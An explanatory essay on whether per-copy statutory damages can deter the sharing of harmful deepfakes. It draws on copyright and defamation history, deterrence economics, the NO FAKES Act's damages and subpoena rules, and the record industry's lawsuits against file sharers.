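# Whether per-copy damages can deter the spread of harmful deepfakes

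## How damages counted per copy are supposed to deter

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, recording or video of an identifiable person. Some are harmless, but lawmakers worry about those made or spread without the person's consent and to the person's harm, above all fake nude pictures. Victims who sue over them struggle to prove their losses, because humiliation is hard to value in money and nobody can say which of several thousand reposts led to a woman losing her job. Legislatures can address this with statutory damages, a sum or range set by law that a winning plaintiff may claim without proving any loss. The main American bill on deepfakes, the NO FAKES Act, has a $5,000-per-copy clause. Such clauses are meant to discourage sharing by making people liable for each copy.

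Suppose the law sets damages at $1,000 per copy. A man posts a fake nude video of a former colleague once on a social media site, and 5,000 other accounts reshare it. One of those accounts sends it to 40 group chats, and the others share it once each.

Per-work damages are a fixed sum that a wrongdoer owes once for each work, however many copies he made. Under that rule everyone in the example owes $1,000, including the owner of the busy account. Per-copy damages are a fixed sum for each copy, share or transmission, so the total grows with the spread, and the owner of the busy account owes $40,000. What the first poster owes depends on whether he is liable for other people's copies. If each sharer pays only for his own shares, the first poster owes $1,000 for his one post, the same as a stranger who shared it once. If he also pays for the copies that other people make downstream, he owes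 $5,040,000 for all 5,040 shares.

The choice between these two counting rules decides whom the law threatens. Charging people for their own shares puts the pressure on thousands of resharers, each of whom may owe too little to be worth a lawyer's time. Charging the first poster for downstream copies puts the pressure on the person who did the most damage, but his debt then depends on what strangers do afterwards, which he can neither predict nor stop. A legislature that adopts both rules has to say whether the victim may collect twice for the same copy. It also has to define a copy. A message to a group chat with 300 members could count as one copy or 300, and a video that stays on a page could count once or once per view.

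### From sheets to works

Copyright law has already faced most of these questions. Bracha and Syed (2020), in *The Wrongs of Copyright's Statutory Damages*, trace its fixed sums back to Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710, by way of the copyright laws that American states passed in the 1780s. Under the first federal law, the *Copyright Act of 1790*, anyone who reprinted a map, chart or book without permission had to pay fifty cents for every sheet found in their possession and surrender the sheets to the author, who had to destroy them. Half of the money went to the author and half to the United States. A printer with 300 pirated copies of a ten-sheet book would have owed $1,500. Copies that had already reached readers added nothing to this sum, because the law charged only for sheets the printer still held.

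Congress kept the per-copy idea in *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909) but turned it into a guide for judges. An owner could claim his actual damages and the infringer's profits. In place of these, the court could award whatever amount seemed just, and it could use a schedule to set that amount: $10 for every infringing copy of a painting, statue or sculpture, $1 for every copy of most other works, and $50 for each delivery of someone else's lecture. For plays, the rate was $100 for the first infringing performance and $50 for each later one. The total had to be between $250 and $5,000, except for newspaper copies of photographs, which had a lower range. At a dollar a copy, damages rose with the number of copies only between 250 and 5,000. An infringer who had printed 5,000 copies could print another 100,000 without owing more in statutory damages.

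The 1909 schedule covered copies that the infringer or his agents and employees had made, sold or held. Both early laws therefore charged people for their own copies but not for copies made downstream. Congress also wrote that the sums "shall not be regarded as a penalty". In a 2009 passage reprinted in Techdirt's *Why Ridiculous Statutory Rates For File Sharing Are Inappropriate*, the legal scholars Pamela Samuelson and Tara Wheatland conclude that the 1909 damages served mainly to compensate owners who could not prove their losses. They accept that Congress must also have wanted the $250 floor and the $5,000 ceiling to deter.

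In 1976 Congress stopped counting copies when setting statutory damages for copyright infringement. Section 504 of the copyright title of the U.S. Code now gives the owner one award for "all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work". The award ranges from $750 to $30,000, but can rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful or fall to $200 if it was innocent. (The 1976 range was $250 to $10,000, with up to $50,000 for wilful infringement; Congress raised the amounts in 1988 and 1999.) The House committee behind the Act explained in a report, reprinted in the U.S. Code, that a single infringer of a single work owes a single amount, "no matter how many acts of infringement are involved in the action". Someone who infringes three works owes three awards, but all the parts of a compilation count as one work.

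Modern American copyright law does not count damages per copy. Somebody who uploads a song owes one award whether three people download it or three million do. Courts may consider the scope of the infringement when they set an award within the statutory range, so the number of copies can affect the amount, but it does not multiply the award. Awards multiply with the number of works and the number of infringers who acted separately. The House committee said explicitly that people who infringe together share one award, while people who infringe the same work independently each owe their own. Under a copyright-style rule, the 5,000 resharers of the fake video would each face a separate claim, so anyone who shared it once would fare no better under per-work counting than under per-copy counting. The two rules give different results for people who shared it many times and for its source.

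Record companies tried to revive downstream counting in their suit against LimeWire, a file-sharing service, by arguing for an award for each infringement by its users. The defendants calculated that this could come to $75 trillion, which they described as more than the combined economic output and national debt of the United States (Shisha, 2024, *Infringement Episodes*). The judge called the result absurd and limited the companies to one award per work. Shisha argues that even the per-work rule allows large totals in minor cases, as in the verdicts against individual file sharers, and would replace it with one award for each connected episode of infringement. A per-copy law for deepfakes would do the opposite, since sharing one in 40 group chats in a single evening would lead to 40 awards.

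One advantage of a fixed price over the copyright ranges is that people can know it in advance. Brady, Germano and Sprigman (2022), in *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act*, collected 277 awards that American courts made in contested cases between January 2009 and May 2020. The most common award was the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, and more than half were under $6,000, but nearly a fifth exceeded $30,000. The median was $20,000 for juries and $3,775 for judges. Drawing on the legal scholar Samuel Bray, Brady et al. point out that ordinary people, who tend to underestimate penalties, will struggle to guess where in this range their own case would land. "$1,000 a share" is much easier to grasp. The downstream rule removes that clarity, because the first poster knows the price per share but not how many shares there will be.

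### One claim for each publication

Defamation law also once allowed a separate claim for each copy and later stopped, for different reasons. Under the old common law, every sale or delivery of a copy of a libel was a new publication and gave the victim a new claim. The extreme case is the English decision *Duke of Brunswick v. Harmer* (1849). A newspaper had printed something defamatory about the Duke in 1830, and his agent bought a copy seventeen years later. The time limit for suing was six years, but the court held that this sale was a new publication and allowed the claim. By the middle of the twentieth century, a national magazine that printed one libel faced as many as 3,900,000 possible claims, one per reader, according to Warner, in *Multistate Publication in Radio and Television*.

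Beginning with a Missouri decision in 1908, American courts replaced this over several decades with the single publication rule. It treats a whole edition of a newspaper, magazine or book as one publication that gives rise to one claim, and the time limit for suing runs from the edition's first release. The New York case that did most to establish the rule was *Gregoire v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* in 1948. The publisher had sold sixty copies of an old book from stock in the year before the lawsuit, and the court held that those sales did not restart the time limit. A model statute of 1952 applied the rule to invasion of privacy and "any other tort founded upon any single publication" as well as libel, so it covers much of what a deepfake victim would plead. The rule also protects online publishers. Thompson Coburn (2015), a law firm, reported a federal appeals court decision that applied it to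 the internet. England kept the old rule until its Defamation Act of 2013.

In *Ogden v. Association of United States Army* (1959), Judge Holtzoff reviewed the whole history of the single-publication rule and wrote that the number of copies the public received remains a factor in setting defamation damages. A libel that a million people read can bring higher damages than one that a hundred read, but the plaintiff has to persuade a jury of the difference. The rule also does not protect people who independently pass on a libel. The treatise that Holtzoff quoted on the common law allowed a suit against anyone who sold or gave away a copy, unless he could satisfy the jury that he did not know what was in it.

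Holtzoff objected that counting copies would produce many needless lawsuits and leave publishers exposed to suits forever. Neither objection rules out per-copy damages for deepfakes. A statute can require the victim to put all of one defendant's copies into one suit. The second objection is harder to answer, because people can dig up and reshare a video years after it first appeared, and each revival may well hurt the victim as much as the first round. For such videos, the old English rule looks less unreasonable than it did to American judges, who were thinking of sixty old books in a warehouse.

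### Harm divided by the chance of paying

Two bodies of law tried counting copies and abandoned it, so the case for returning to it has to rest on economics. In 1968 Gary Becker described lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, in which a person weighs what he stands to gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham had an early version of this idea in the eighteenth century. In a lawsuit, the penalty multiplied by its probability is the wrongdoer's expected liability, meaning the amount the victim can collect times the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay.

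If everybody who did harm had to pay for it, damages equal to the harm would be enough. Most do not have to. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that a court should ordinarily go beyond the harm if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability, so as to make up for that chance. The amount follows in one step. Call the harm *h*, the chance of having to pay *p* and the damages *D*. Before he acts, the wrongdoer expects to pay *p* × *D*. For that to equal the harm,

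*D* = *h* / *p*.

Suppose that each share of the fake video does $100 of harm and that one sharer in a thousand ever pays damages. For a sharer's expected liability to equal the harm, damages must be $100 divided by 1/1,000, or $100,000 a share. The $1,000 a share in the earlier example is then a hundred times too low, since it makes the expected liability only $1. This calculation is the main defence of large per-copy sums, which look vindictive beside the harm of one click.

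The $100 figure is a simplification. The first fifty people who see the video may include the victim's family and employer, while the fifty-thousandth viewer has never heard of her, so a flat amount per copy is too low for early copies and too high for later ones. Harm may also be the wrong basis for setting damages. Economists set damages equal to harm because they want people to keep doing things whose benefits exceed their costs, like driving, but there is no such reason to preserve some level of sharing fake nude videos. Polinsky and Shavell mention a second ground for extra damages that fits better here, which is to strip people of the illicit gains they get from malicious acts. For that purpose, the expected liability only has to exceed what the sharer gains from sharing. A stranger who forwards a clip for amusement may value doing so at a dollar or two, so if the chance of being held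 liable is one in a thousand, damages of about $2,000 per copy would be enough. They would not be enough to deter an ex-boyfriend with a grudge or a site that sells subscriptions. Per-copy damages therefore have the best chance of deterring casual resharers, provided they have heard of them.

Bracha and Syed accept the arithmetic but object that it is unfair to the few who are caught. They compare it to a tax that pays for books and music but, to save on administration, falls on only one user in a hundred. Those taxpayers would have a fair complaint, and so, they argue, does an infringer who pays a hundred times the harm because ninety-nine others got away. They grant that the infringer, unlike the taxpayer, broke the law, but answer that he deserves a heavier burden only in proportion to his own fault, which does not depend on how many others escaped. The argument loses some of its force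 with intimate deepfakes. Bracha and Syed themselves contrast copyright infringement, which harms owners financially, with wrongs against the person, and most people would count spreading a fake nude video of a colleague among the latter. The argument keeps its force for someone who forwarded a clip once, half believing it was real, and who under the formula would owe $100,000 because 999 others were never found.

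This also assumes that he has $100,000 to pay. A defendant is judgment-proof if he has too little money or reachable property to pay a court award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of somebody with assets of $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 as he would treat one of $30,000, because that is all he can lose. In Shavell's model, when people must pay for whatever harm they cause, those with very few assets make no effort to avoid accidents, and above that point effort rises with wealth. Expected liability is therefore *p* times the smaller of *D* and the collectable assets. If the sharer of the fake video has $10,000 in collectable assets, his expected liability is $10,000 divided by 1,000, or $10, which is a tenth of the harm, and it stays at $10 even if the damages are raised to a million dollars.

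Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize scholars for using "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms. A disappearing defendant escapes liability because nobody catches him, and a judgment-proof one because he cannot pay. The distinction matters for deepfakes because higher damages can make up for defendants who disappear, as long as those who are caught can pay, but do nothing about defendants who lack the money.

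The two problems together undercut per-copy counting in particular, because a low chance of paying calls for high damages per copy, and those use up an ordinary person's assets at once. At $100,000 a share, the owner of the busy account loses his whole $10,000 with the first group chat, and the other 39 add nothing to what he pays. Likewise, the first poster under the downstream rule loses no more if the video goes viral than if two people reshare it. At $100 a share, the account holder would owe $4,000 and could pay it, so every extra chat would add to the bill. But with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying, each extra chat would add only ten cents to his expected cost. No amount per copy solves this for a defendant of modest means without a better chance of making him pay.

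Shavell considered the possible remedies. Compulsory liability insurance works for motorists but is hard to imagine for people who share videos, and requiring a minimum level of wealth to take part in an activity is no more useful here. Two other remedies carry over. One is extending liability to parties who have assets and some control over the wrongdoer, which on the internet points to the platforms. The other is criminal punishment, which can reach people who have no assets but can still lose their liberty, though Shavell added that criminal sanctions are costly for society to impose.

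Criminologists have reached a similar conclusion about the chance of paying. Their research, which Daniel Nagin among others has reviewed, generally finds that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. One reason is that a penalty influences only those who think it might happen to them, and most offenders expect to get away with it. Many don't know what the penalty is. Punishment also comes months or years after the act, and people who act on impulse give little weight to distant events, so a fifth year in prison adds less to the threat than the first. Becker had already noticed the pattern. In his model, a 10 percent rise in the chance of punishment and a 10 percent rise in its size add equally to the expected penalty, so he reasoned that offenders who respond more to the first must prefer risk. With money damages, a larger award also adds no deterrence once it exceeds what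 the defendant owns, while doubling the chance of paying doubles his expected liability at any level of wealth. In the example, making one sharer in a hundred pay instead of one in a thousand would raise the expected liability from $10 to the full $100 without changing the damages per copy.

Most of that research concerns police and prisons, so applying it to civil lawsuits is an inference. There is less direct evidence on civil damages. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998) compared American states that allow punitive damages with states that do not, on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no significant deterrent effect. Those defendants were largely companies and professionals who caused harm by accident, and punitive awards are hard to predict, so the finding is weak evidence of how an individual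 would respond to a known sum for a deliberate act. It is still evidence against assuming that the legal threat of large enough damages will change behaviour by itself.

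## The NO FAKES Act: $5,000 per copy, up to a cap

An ordinary person soon runs out of money to pay damages that grow with every copy, so per-copy damages may work better against richer defendants. The NO FAKES Act sets a flat sum per work for individuals and reserves per-copy damages for online services that make no good-faith effort to follow the bill's rules on removing material.

The NO FAKES Act is in its fourth version. The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) lists a discussion draft in 2023 and introductions in 2024 and 2025, none of which became law. Senators Chris Coons (D-Delaware) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) led the group that introduced the current version, S. 4591, on May 20, 2026. House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8915.

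The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, highly realistic computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular person, in an image or recording that the person never appeared in or that materially alters what they did. The term covers both deepfakes and harmless imitations. Anyone who knowingly shows, distributes or transmits a replica to the public without permission would be liable, but someone who makes one and keeps it private would not.

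### What each defendant owes

An individual would owe $5,000 for each work, meaning each fake picture or video, however many times he shared it. A company that is not an online service would owe $25,000 per work, as would an online service that had made a good-faith effort to meet the bill's obligations. A service that had made no such effort would owe $5,000 for every display, copy and transmission of the replica, and for every "instance" of its being available on the service, up to $750,000 per work.

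These sums are minimums. The victim can instead claim her actual damages plus the defendant's profits if that total is higher. The court may add uncapped punitive damages if the defendant acted wilfully and the victim proves malice, fraud, or that he knew or avoided knowing that he was breaking the law. A winning plaintiff also collects reasonable attorney's fees, but a winning defendant collects them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith.

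The obligations on services resemble those in copyright law. Sites built on user uploads must register an agent to receive complaints. After a valid notice, a service must remove the material as soon as feasible and tell both sides it has done so. Upload sites must also take down later uploads that match the removed file's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. A service that does all this has a safe harbour, meaning it is protected from liability. The $25,000 sum therefore applies to a service that built the system but mishandled a notice.

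The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026, and replaced its entire text. The new version, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, was reported on June 24 and keeps the original dollar amounts. The clause on uncooperative services now counts each "unauthorized display, copy made, transmission, and instance", so displays the person authorized do not add to the damages. The committee also added a defence for a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who is unknown to the public or whose likeness has no commercial value. This defence would not protect a man who deliberately made a fake video of a former colleague.

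### What the cap does to the count

At $5,000 a copy, a service reaches the $750,000 cap with the 150th copy.

| Copies on the service | Owed without a cap | Owed under the bill | Per copy under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| 150 | $750,000 | $750,000 | $5,000 |
| 5,040 | $25.2 million | $750,000 | $149 |
| 1,000,000 | $5 billion | $750,000 | $0.75 |

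The 5,040 copies are the shares of the fake video in the earlier example, assuming they all happened on one uncooperative site. The five billion dollars in the last row resembles the LimeWire claim, and the drafters presumably wanted to avoid anything like it. Because of the cap, the service owes nothing more after the 150th copy. Congress made a similar choice in 1909, but here the damages stop rising much sooner.

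The damages may reach the $750,000 cap almost at once. If each view counts as a "display", 150 views are enough, and a video on a busy site gets those in minutes. On that reading, the clause in effect sets a flat $750,000 per work for nearly any deepfake that people watch, and the per-copy amount matters only for obscure ones. For those, oddly, a service that made no effort to comply and hosted a single copy would owe $5,000, while one that tried to comply and failed would owe $25,000. The service that made no effort would owe that much only if it hosted five copies.

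The $750,000 cap applies to each work, so a site that ignored valid notices about 1,000 different fake videos could owe $750 million. This gives sites a reason to have a working removal system, but very little reason to stop a particular video from going viral once 150 copies are up and the cap is reached. At the $100 of harm per share assumed earlier, the cap covers the harm from 7,500 shares, while a video with a million shares would do $100 million of harm.

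The per-copy charge applies only to online services. These include sites that mainly offer the public user-uploaded material, such as social networks and video sites, and music services with a significant amount of such material. Search engines, app stores, cloud storage and web hosts count as online services only if they register an agent. A host that never registers would give up the safe harbour, but like any other company it would owe $25,000 per work, rather than a per-copy charge, if it knew that the replica was unauthorized or avoided finding out.

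The bill also covers tools for making deepfakes. Someone who distributes a product designed mainly to produce unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" would owe $5,000 per product as an individual or $25,000 as a company. An online service that had made no effort to comply would owe $750,000. The bill excludes from its definition of an online service any website whose main function is to distribute such a tool, apparently to deny those sites the safe harbour, but this also exempts them from the $750,000 penalty. An app store that had registered and then ignored its obligations could owe thirty times as much for offering the tool as the company that built it. An app that undresses anybody in any photo might escape this clause because it is not designed for specifically identified people.

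### The individual's $5,000

Much of the case for fixed damages concerns access to the courts. In its 2024 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas*, the U.S. Copyright Office recommended a federal law against knowingly distributing unauthorized replicas. It favoured statutory damages, attorney's fees for the winning side, or both, so that people could use the law whatever their financial resources. Without fixed damages or a way to recover legal fees, a schoolgirl depicted in a fake nude may find no lawyer willing to take her case.

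Senator Coons wants the same right for Taylor Swift and for "an 8th grader in Wilmington", according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The RIAA, the record companies' trade group, says in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* that the bill "mitigates costly litigation". Fixed damages do help people settle, since neither side needs an expert to value the harm.

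An award of $5,000 may still not be enough to deter sharing. If one sharer in a thousand ever pays, as assumed earlier, the expected liability is $5. That is more than the dollar or two a stranger might get out of forwarding a clip, so it could deter casual resharers. It is a much weaker deterrent for the owner of the busy account, whose expected liability for sending the video to 40 group chats is the same $5, or about 12 cents a chat. He might not owe anything, because the bill covers making a replica available to the public, and a court might decide that a private chat is not public.

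Charging him per copy would only raise his expected liability from $5 to $10. Forty shares at $5,000 come to $200,000, but a court can collect only $10,000 from him. For people like him, the flat sum gives up little deterrence and leaves a debt they could pay.

The first poster is the harder case. At $100 a share, his video has done $504,000 of harm, and the fixed award of $5,000 is about 1 percent of that. The victim may well guess who he is, so his chance of having to pay could be far higher than one in a thousand, but the award would be too small even if he were certain to pay. It also doesn't increase as the video spreads. To recover for the spread, the victim has to prove actual damages, which a fixed award is supposed to spare her from doing.

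The $5,000 is only the floor. If an ex-boyfriend posts a fake nude out of spite, his motive gives the plaintiff most of her case for punitive damages, and in a contested suit he may also have to pay her legal fees, which alone could be several times the fixed sum. But both make the total hard to predict, and someone deciding whether to post is unlikely to have worked it out. The plaintiff also can't collect more than he has. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026) that the sponsors do not want to give "scammers and online predators a free pass". Such people have more to gain than a bored stranger does, and more practice at hiding.

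Calculating damages per work also produces some strange results among individuals. A man who used an app to make 20 fake pictures of a classmate and posted them on a public page where ten people saw them would owe $100,000, while a man whose single video reached a million people would owe $5,000. The bill does not define "work" and has no equivalent of copyright's rule that a compilation is one work. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, also covers sexual deepfakes and sets a much larger fixed sum per victim.

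An individual who reshares a replica is liable only if he knew that it was unauthorized or wilfully avoided knowing, and he owes nothing if he removes it as soon as he feasibly can after finding out. This largely meets the complaint about the person who forwards a clip once, half believing that it is real. It also gives the victim something more useful than a $5,000 claim, because a resharer who is told that the video is fake has to delete it promptly to avoid liability. If the 5,000 resharers in the example all knew and all refused to delete the video, they would owe $25 million in total, more than thirty times the most that the site could owe in fixed damages for it.

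### Who may sue, and whom they can find

The person in the replica can sue, and so can a parent or guardian if that person is under 18. Anyone who has acquired the right to authorize the replica, by licence or inheritance, can also sue. If the replica involves a recording artist, so can a record company that has an exclusive contract with the artist. Each plaintiff has three years to sue from when they discovered the violation, or should have discovered it. Someone who reposts an old video commits a new violation, so the victim can sue them even if the first posting was long ago.

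A living person can license the right but cannot sell it outright. A licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. A child's licence can last no more than five years, needs court approval and ends when the child turns 18. Union agreements that deal with replicas are exempt from these limits. After death the right passes to heirs for ten years, and they can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total, as long as they keep using the likeness. These rules suit performers and their estates, who can make money from their likeness, better than they suit a victim who wants nobody to see the video. They also mean that some plaintiffs will be companies with legal departments and many claims. Such companies can profit from small fixed awards, as copyright owners have done by suing anonymous downloaders in bulk.

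A victim who knows only an account name would normally have to file a John Doe suit, a lawsuit against an unnamed defendant, and ask the court to order an internet company to identify the defendant. The bill lets her instead send the platform a takedown notice, then go to the clerk of any federal district court with a copy of the notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration that she will use the name only to protect her rights under the bill. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena without a judge first considering the claim.

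The subpoena may do more to deter violators than any of the damages amounts, because it raises the chance that they will have to pay. But the platform has to hand over only the information it has, which may be a throwaway email address and an IP address. Matching the IP address to a customer requires the internet provider's records. Providers count as online services only if they register, and they have little reason to, because the drafters exempted them from liability. A victim who obtains an IP address may therefore still have to file a John Doe suit.

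### Parody, news and false notices

The subpoena can be used against satirists as well as stalkers, so the exclusions from the right matter a lot. The bill excludes replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage, in commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and in documentaries and biographical works that are not presented as authentic recordings. It also exempts fleeting uses and advertisements for the exempt works. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas, and labelling a video as AI-generated is not a defence.

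Anyone who knowingly sends a false takedown notice would owe $25,000 per notice, or actual damages plus legal costs if those are higher. The $25,000 is five times the $5,000 per copy that an individual would owe for a deepfake. A poster who contests a removal with false claims would face the same penalty. Sending a notice without considering in good faith whether an exclusion applies would count as knowingly sending a false one. Because people must send a notice before they can get a subpoena, the penalty would also discourage them from using subpoenas to identify anonymous critics.

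The poster who wants his video back has the harder task, because he must sign a counter-notice in front of a notary, give his address and agree to be sued in federal court. A parodist who publishes under a pseudonym would have to give up the pseudonym. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, says the material goes back up if nobody sues within 14 days, but under the Senate text the service restores it only if it "opts" to. A service that leaves a disputed video up risks $25,000 or more. It owes only actual damages if it has registered an agent and reasonably believes that the video is not a digital replica, but a belief that the video is a parody does not qualify. A service that takes the video down risks nothing comparable, and platforms are already known to remove too much under copyright law.

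Complete Music Update (2026) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Judiciary Committee that the bill would "make it easier to suppress commentary, satire and other lawful speech". Three Republicans on the committee raised similar worries at the June session, including Ted Cruz of Texas, who questioned whether the bill did enough to protect parody made with AI.

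### Held up in the Senate

The committee nevertheless approved the bill without a dissenting vote. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes the vote as coming amid a broader push on children's online safety. The senators who had doubts agreed to keep working with the sponsors. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June.

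On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected for now but said he was happy to work with Blackburn. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting, he asked whether the law might reach the AI-generated images that President Trump shares or satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill would fight scams and did not threaten speech. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz also pointed to his own law, which makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent.

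The reported argument was about whom the law would apply to, not how large the damages would be or how they would be counted. An objection blocks only the fast route, so the Senate's leaders could still schedule an ordinary debate and vote. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

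## The recording industry's lawsuits against file sharers

From September 2003 to August 2008, the major American record companies sued thousands of ordinary people for sharing music online. Their campaign is the closest thing to a test of a per-share law on deepfakes. The companies traced strangers through their internet connections, claimed fixed sums without proving a loss, and hoped the lawsuits would deter everyone else.

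The suits concerned peer-to-peer networks, where users copy files directly from one another's computers instead of from a central site. Anyone who joined Kazaa, the most popular network in 2003, could share a folder of songs with millions of strangers. The record companies first sued the firms behind the software. They shut down Napster, the first big network, but Kazaa, LimeWire and others replaced it. In the summer of 2003 the record companies' trade group, the RIAA, announced that it would sue users.

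### From an address to a name

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the campaign and fought parts of it in court, has published the fullest history of it. According to EFF (2008), the RIAA's investigators used the same software as file sharers, searched for songs that RIAA members owned, and recorded the IP address of each computer offering them. They pursued people who let others copy their files, but not those who only downloaded. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers* noted at the time that the RIAA aimed its first suits at people sharing 1,000 songs or more.

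To identify the person behind an internet address, the RIAA needed the internet provider's records. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 let copyright owners get these records quickly, without filing a lawsuit, through a subpoena like the one in the NO FAKES Act. In August and September 2003 the RIAA sent providers more than 1,500 of these subpoenas, and on September 8 it filed its first lawsuits, against 261 people.

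The companies could subpoena providers for customers' names without first suing until December 2003, when a federal appeals court agreed with Verizon, a provider that had fought the subpoenas, that they covered only material stored on a provider's own computers. The songs were on the customers' computers. From January 2004 the companies had to file John Doe suits to get the names, but this hardly slowed them. They brought 382 suits in the last four months of 2003 and 5,460 in 2004.

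That ruling would not block the NO FAKES subpoena for a video on a social media site, because the site stores the video. A victim whose video passes directly from phone to phone would face the same problem the record companies faced in 2004, but without their resources. The companies had investigators on contract and a standard complaint they could file repeatedly. They could also afford to lose money on a single case, since each suit was meant to frighten people they had not sued.

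### Thirty thousand targets

By the end of 2005 the record companies had sued 16,087 people. The RIAA stopped announcing totals in February 2006, and by October 2007 press counts had reached 30,000, a figure that seems to include people who only received a threatening letter. Most people settled quickly, usually for about $3,500 according to MPR News' *Woman in file-sharing case asks for reduced judgment* (2009), while EFF gives a range of $3,000 to $11,000. Hiring a lawyer generally cost more than settling, even for someone with a good defence. Ignoring the suit could also cost more, and one court entered a default judgment of $6,200 against a defendant who never answered.

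In 2007 the RIAA adopted a cheaper way to pursue students. It sent letters to universities to pass on to the users of particular IP addresses, offering to settle for around $3,000 within 20 days, and set up a website where they could pay by credit card. Within a year it had sent more than 5,400 letters to 160 schools. The RIAA threatened to sue for at least $750 a song, so a student with a few hundred songs in a shared folder faced a six-figure claim but could settle for a small fraction of that. Fixed damages had most of their effect through these threats, without a case reaching a judge.

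The people who paid were an unrepresentative sample of file sharers. The record companies traced sharers through IP addresses, which identify whoever pays for the internet connection, often a parent or flatmate. One of the first 261 defendants was a twelve-year-old girl in public housing in New York, who settled for $2,000. The companies also sued a woman who had died months earlier and a grandmother whose Macintosh could not run the file-sharing program Kazaa. They dropped those two cases, but nobody knows how many other innocent people settled because it was cheaper than going to court.

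A deepfake law would carry the same risk in a worse form, because few people would want to contest in open court a claim that they had spread a fake nude video of a neighbour, even if it were false. In 2003, a maker of gay pornography used the same kind of subpoena to identify alleged sharers, then let them choose between buying its videos and facing a public lawsuit. Other companies later made a business of exploiting that kind of embarrassment.

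The industry said it had stopped filing such suits in August 2008 and was working with internet providers against the worst offenders, but it did not admit that the suits had failed. That autumn, *Both sides claim victory in US music industry file sharing litigation* (Gain, 2008) reported the RIAA's claim that the suits deterred would-be infringers and taught the public that sharing was illegal. The campaign was also expensive and unpopular, which may help explain why it ended. A Sony executive had called it a "money pit", and EMI, one of the four big companies, had threatened to cut most of its funding for the industry's international trade group.

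Even if all 30,000 targets had paid $3,500, the companies would have taken in $105 million over five years, before paying their investigators and lawyers. National coverage was also much of the point of the suits. Each round received it in 2003, but by 2006 the stories had moved to the back pages or disappeared.

### The two who went to trial

Only two defendants took their cases to a jury verdict. One, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a mother in Brainerd, Minnesota, turned down an offer to settle for $3,000 to $5,000. Investigators had found 1,702 songs in a Kazaa folder linked to her, but the companies sued over only 24. They did not need the rest, because even at the statutory minimum of $750 per song, damages for all of them would have come to nearly $1.3 million, far more than she could have paid.

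Three juries and one judge then put very different prices on the same 24 songs.

| Date | Who decided | Total | Per song |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | First jury | $222,000 | $9,250 |
| June 2009 | Second jury | $1,920,000 | $80,000 |
| January 2010 | Trial judge | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| November 2010 | Third jury | $1,500,000 | $62,500 |
| July 2011 | Trial judge | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| September 2012 | Appeals court | $222,000 | $9,250 |

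The judge, Michael Davis, threw out the first verdict because he had wrongly told the jurors that putting songs in a shared folder counted as distributing them, even if nobody had copied them. The case also shows how hard per-copy damages can be to prove. Kazaa kept no tally that the companies could bring to court, so nobody could say how many times strangers had copied a given song from the defendant's folder. The companies didn't need that number because damages were set per work. A deepfake victim suing per copy could use the share counter on a public site, but, like the record companies, she would have no count for private group chats.

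Davis called the second jury's figure "monstrous and shocking" and cut it to three times the minimum. The companies then offered to settle for $25,000 and give the money to a charity for struggling musicians, according to MPR News' *Minn. woman rejects settlement in song-sharing case* (2010). She refused, the companies rejected the reduced award, and a third jury set new damages. The appeals court restored the original $222,000, holding that it was within constitutional limits. In March 2013 the Supreme Court declined to hear her case.

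"There's no way that they can collect," she had said, according to WUKY (2013). She told the Otago Daily Times that she would file for bankruptcy if the companies came after her, which would probably ruin her credit for seven to ten years, "but my credit's not really that good anyways". This is the position of Shavell's judgment-proof defendant. The RIAA replied that it had been willing to settle from the first day. TorrentFreak's *Convicted Music Pirate Refuses to Work For The RIAA* reported that it offered that summer to reduce the debt if she would do anti-piracy work for it, and that she also refused this offer. By April 2016 the RIAA had not announced any payment from her, and she has probably paid nothing.

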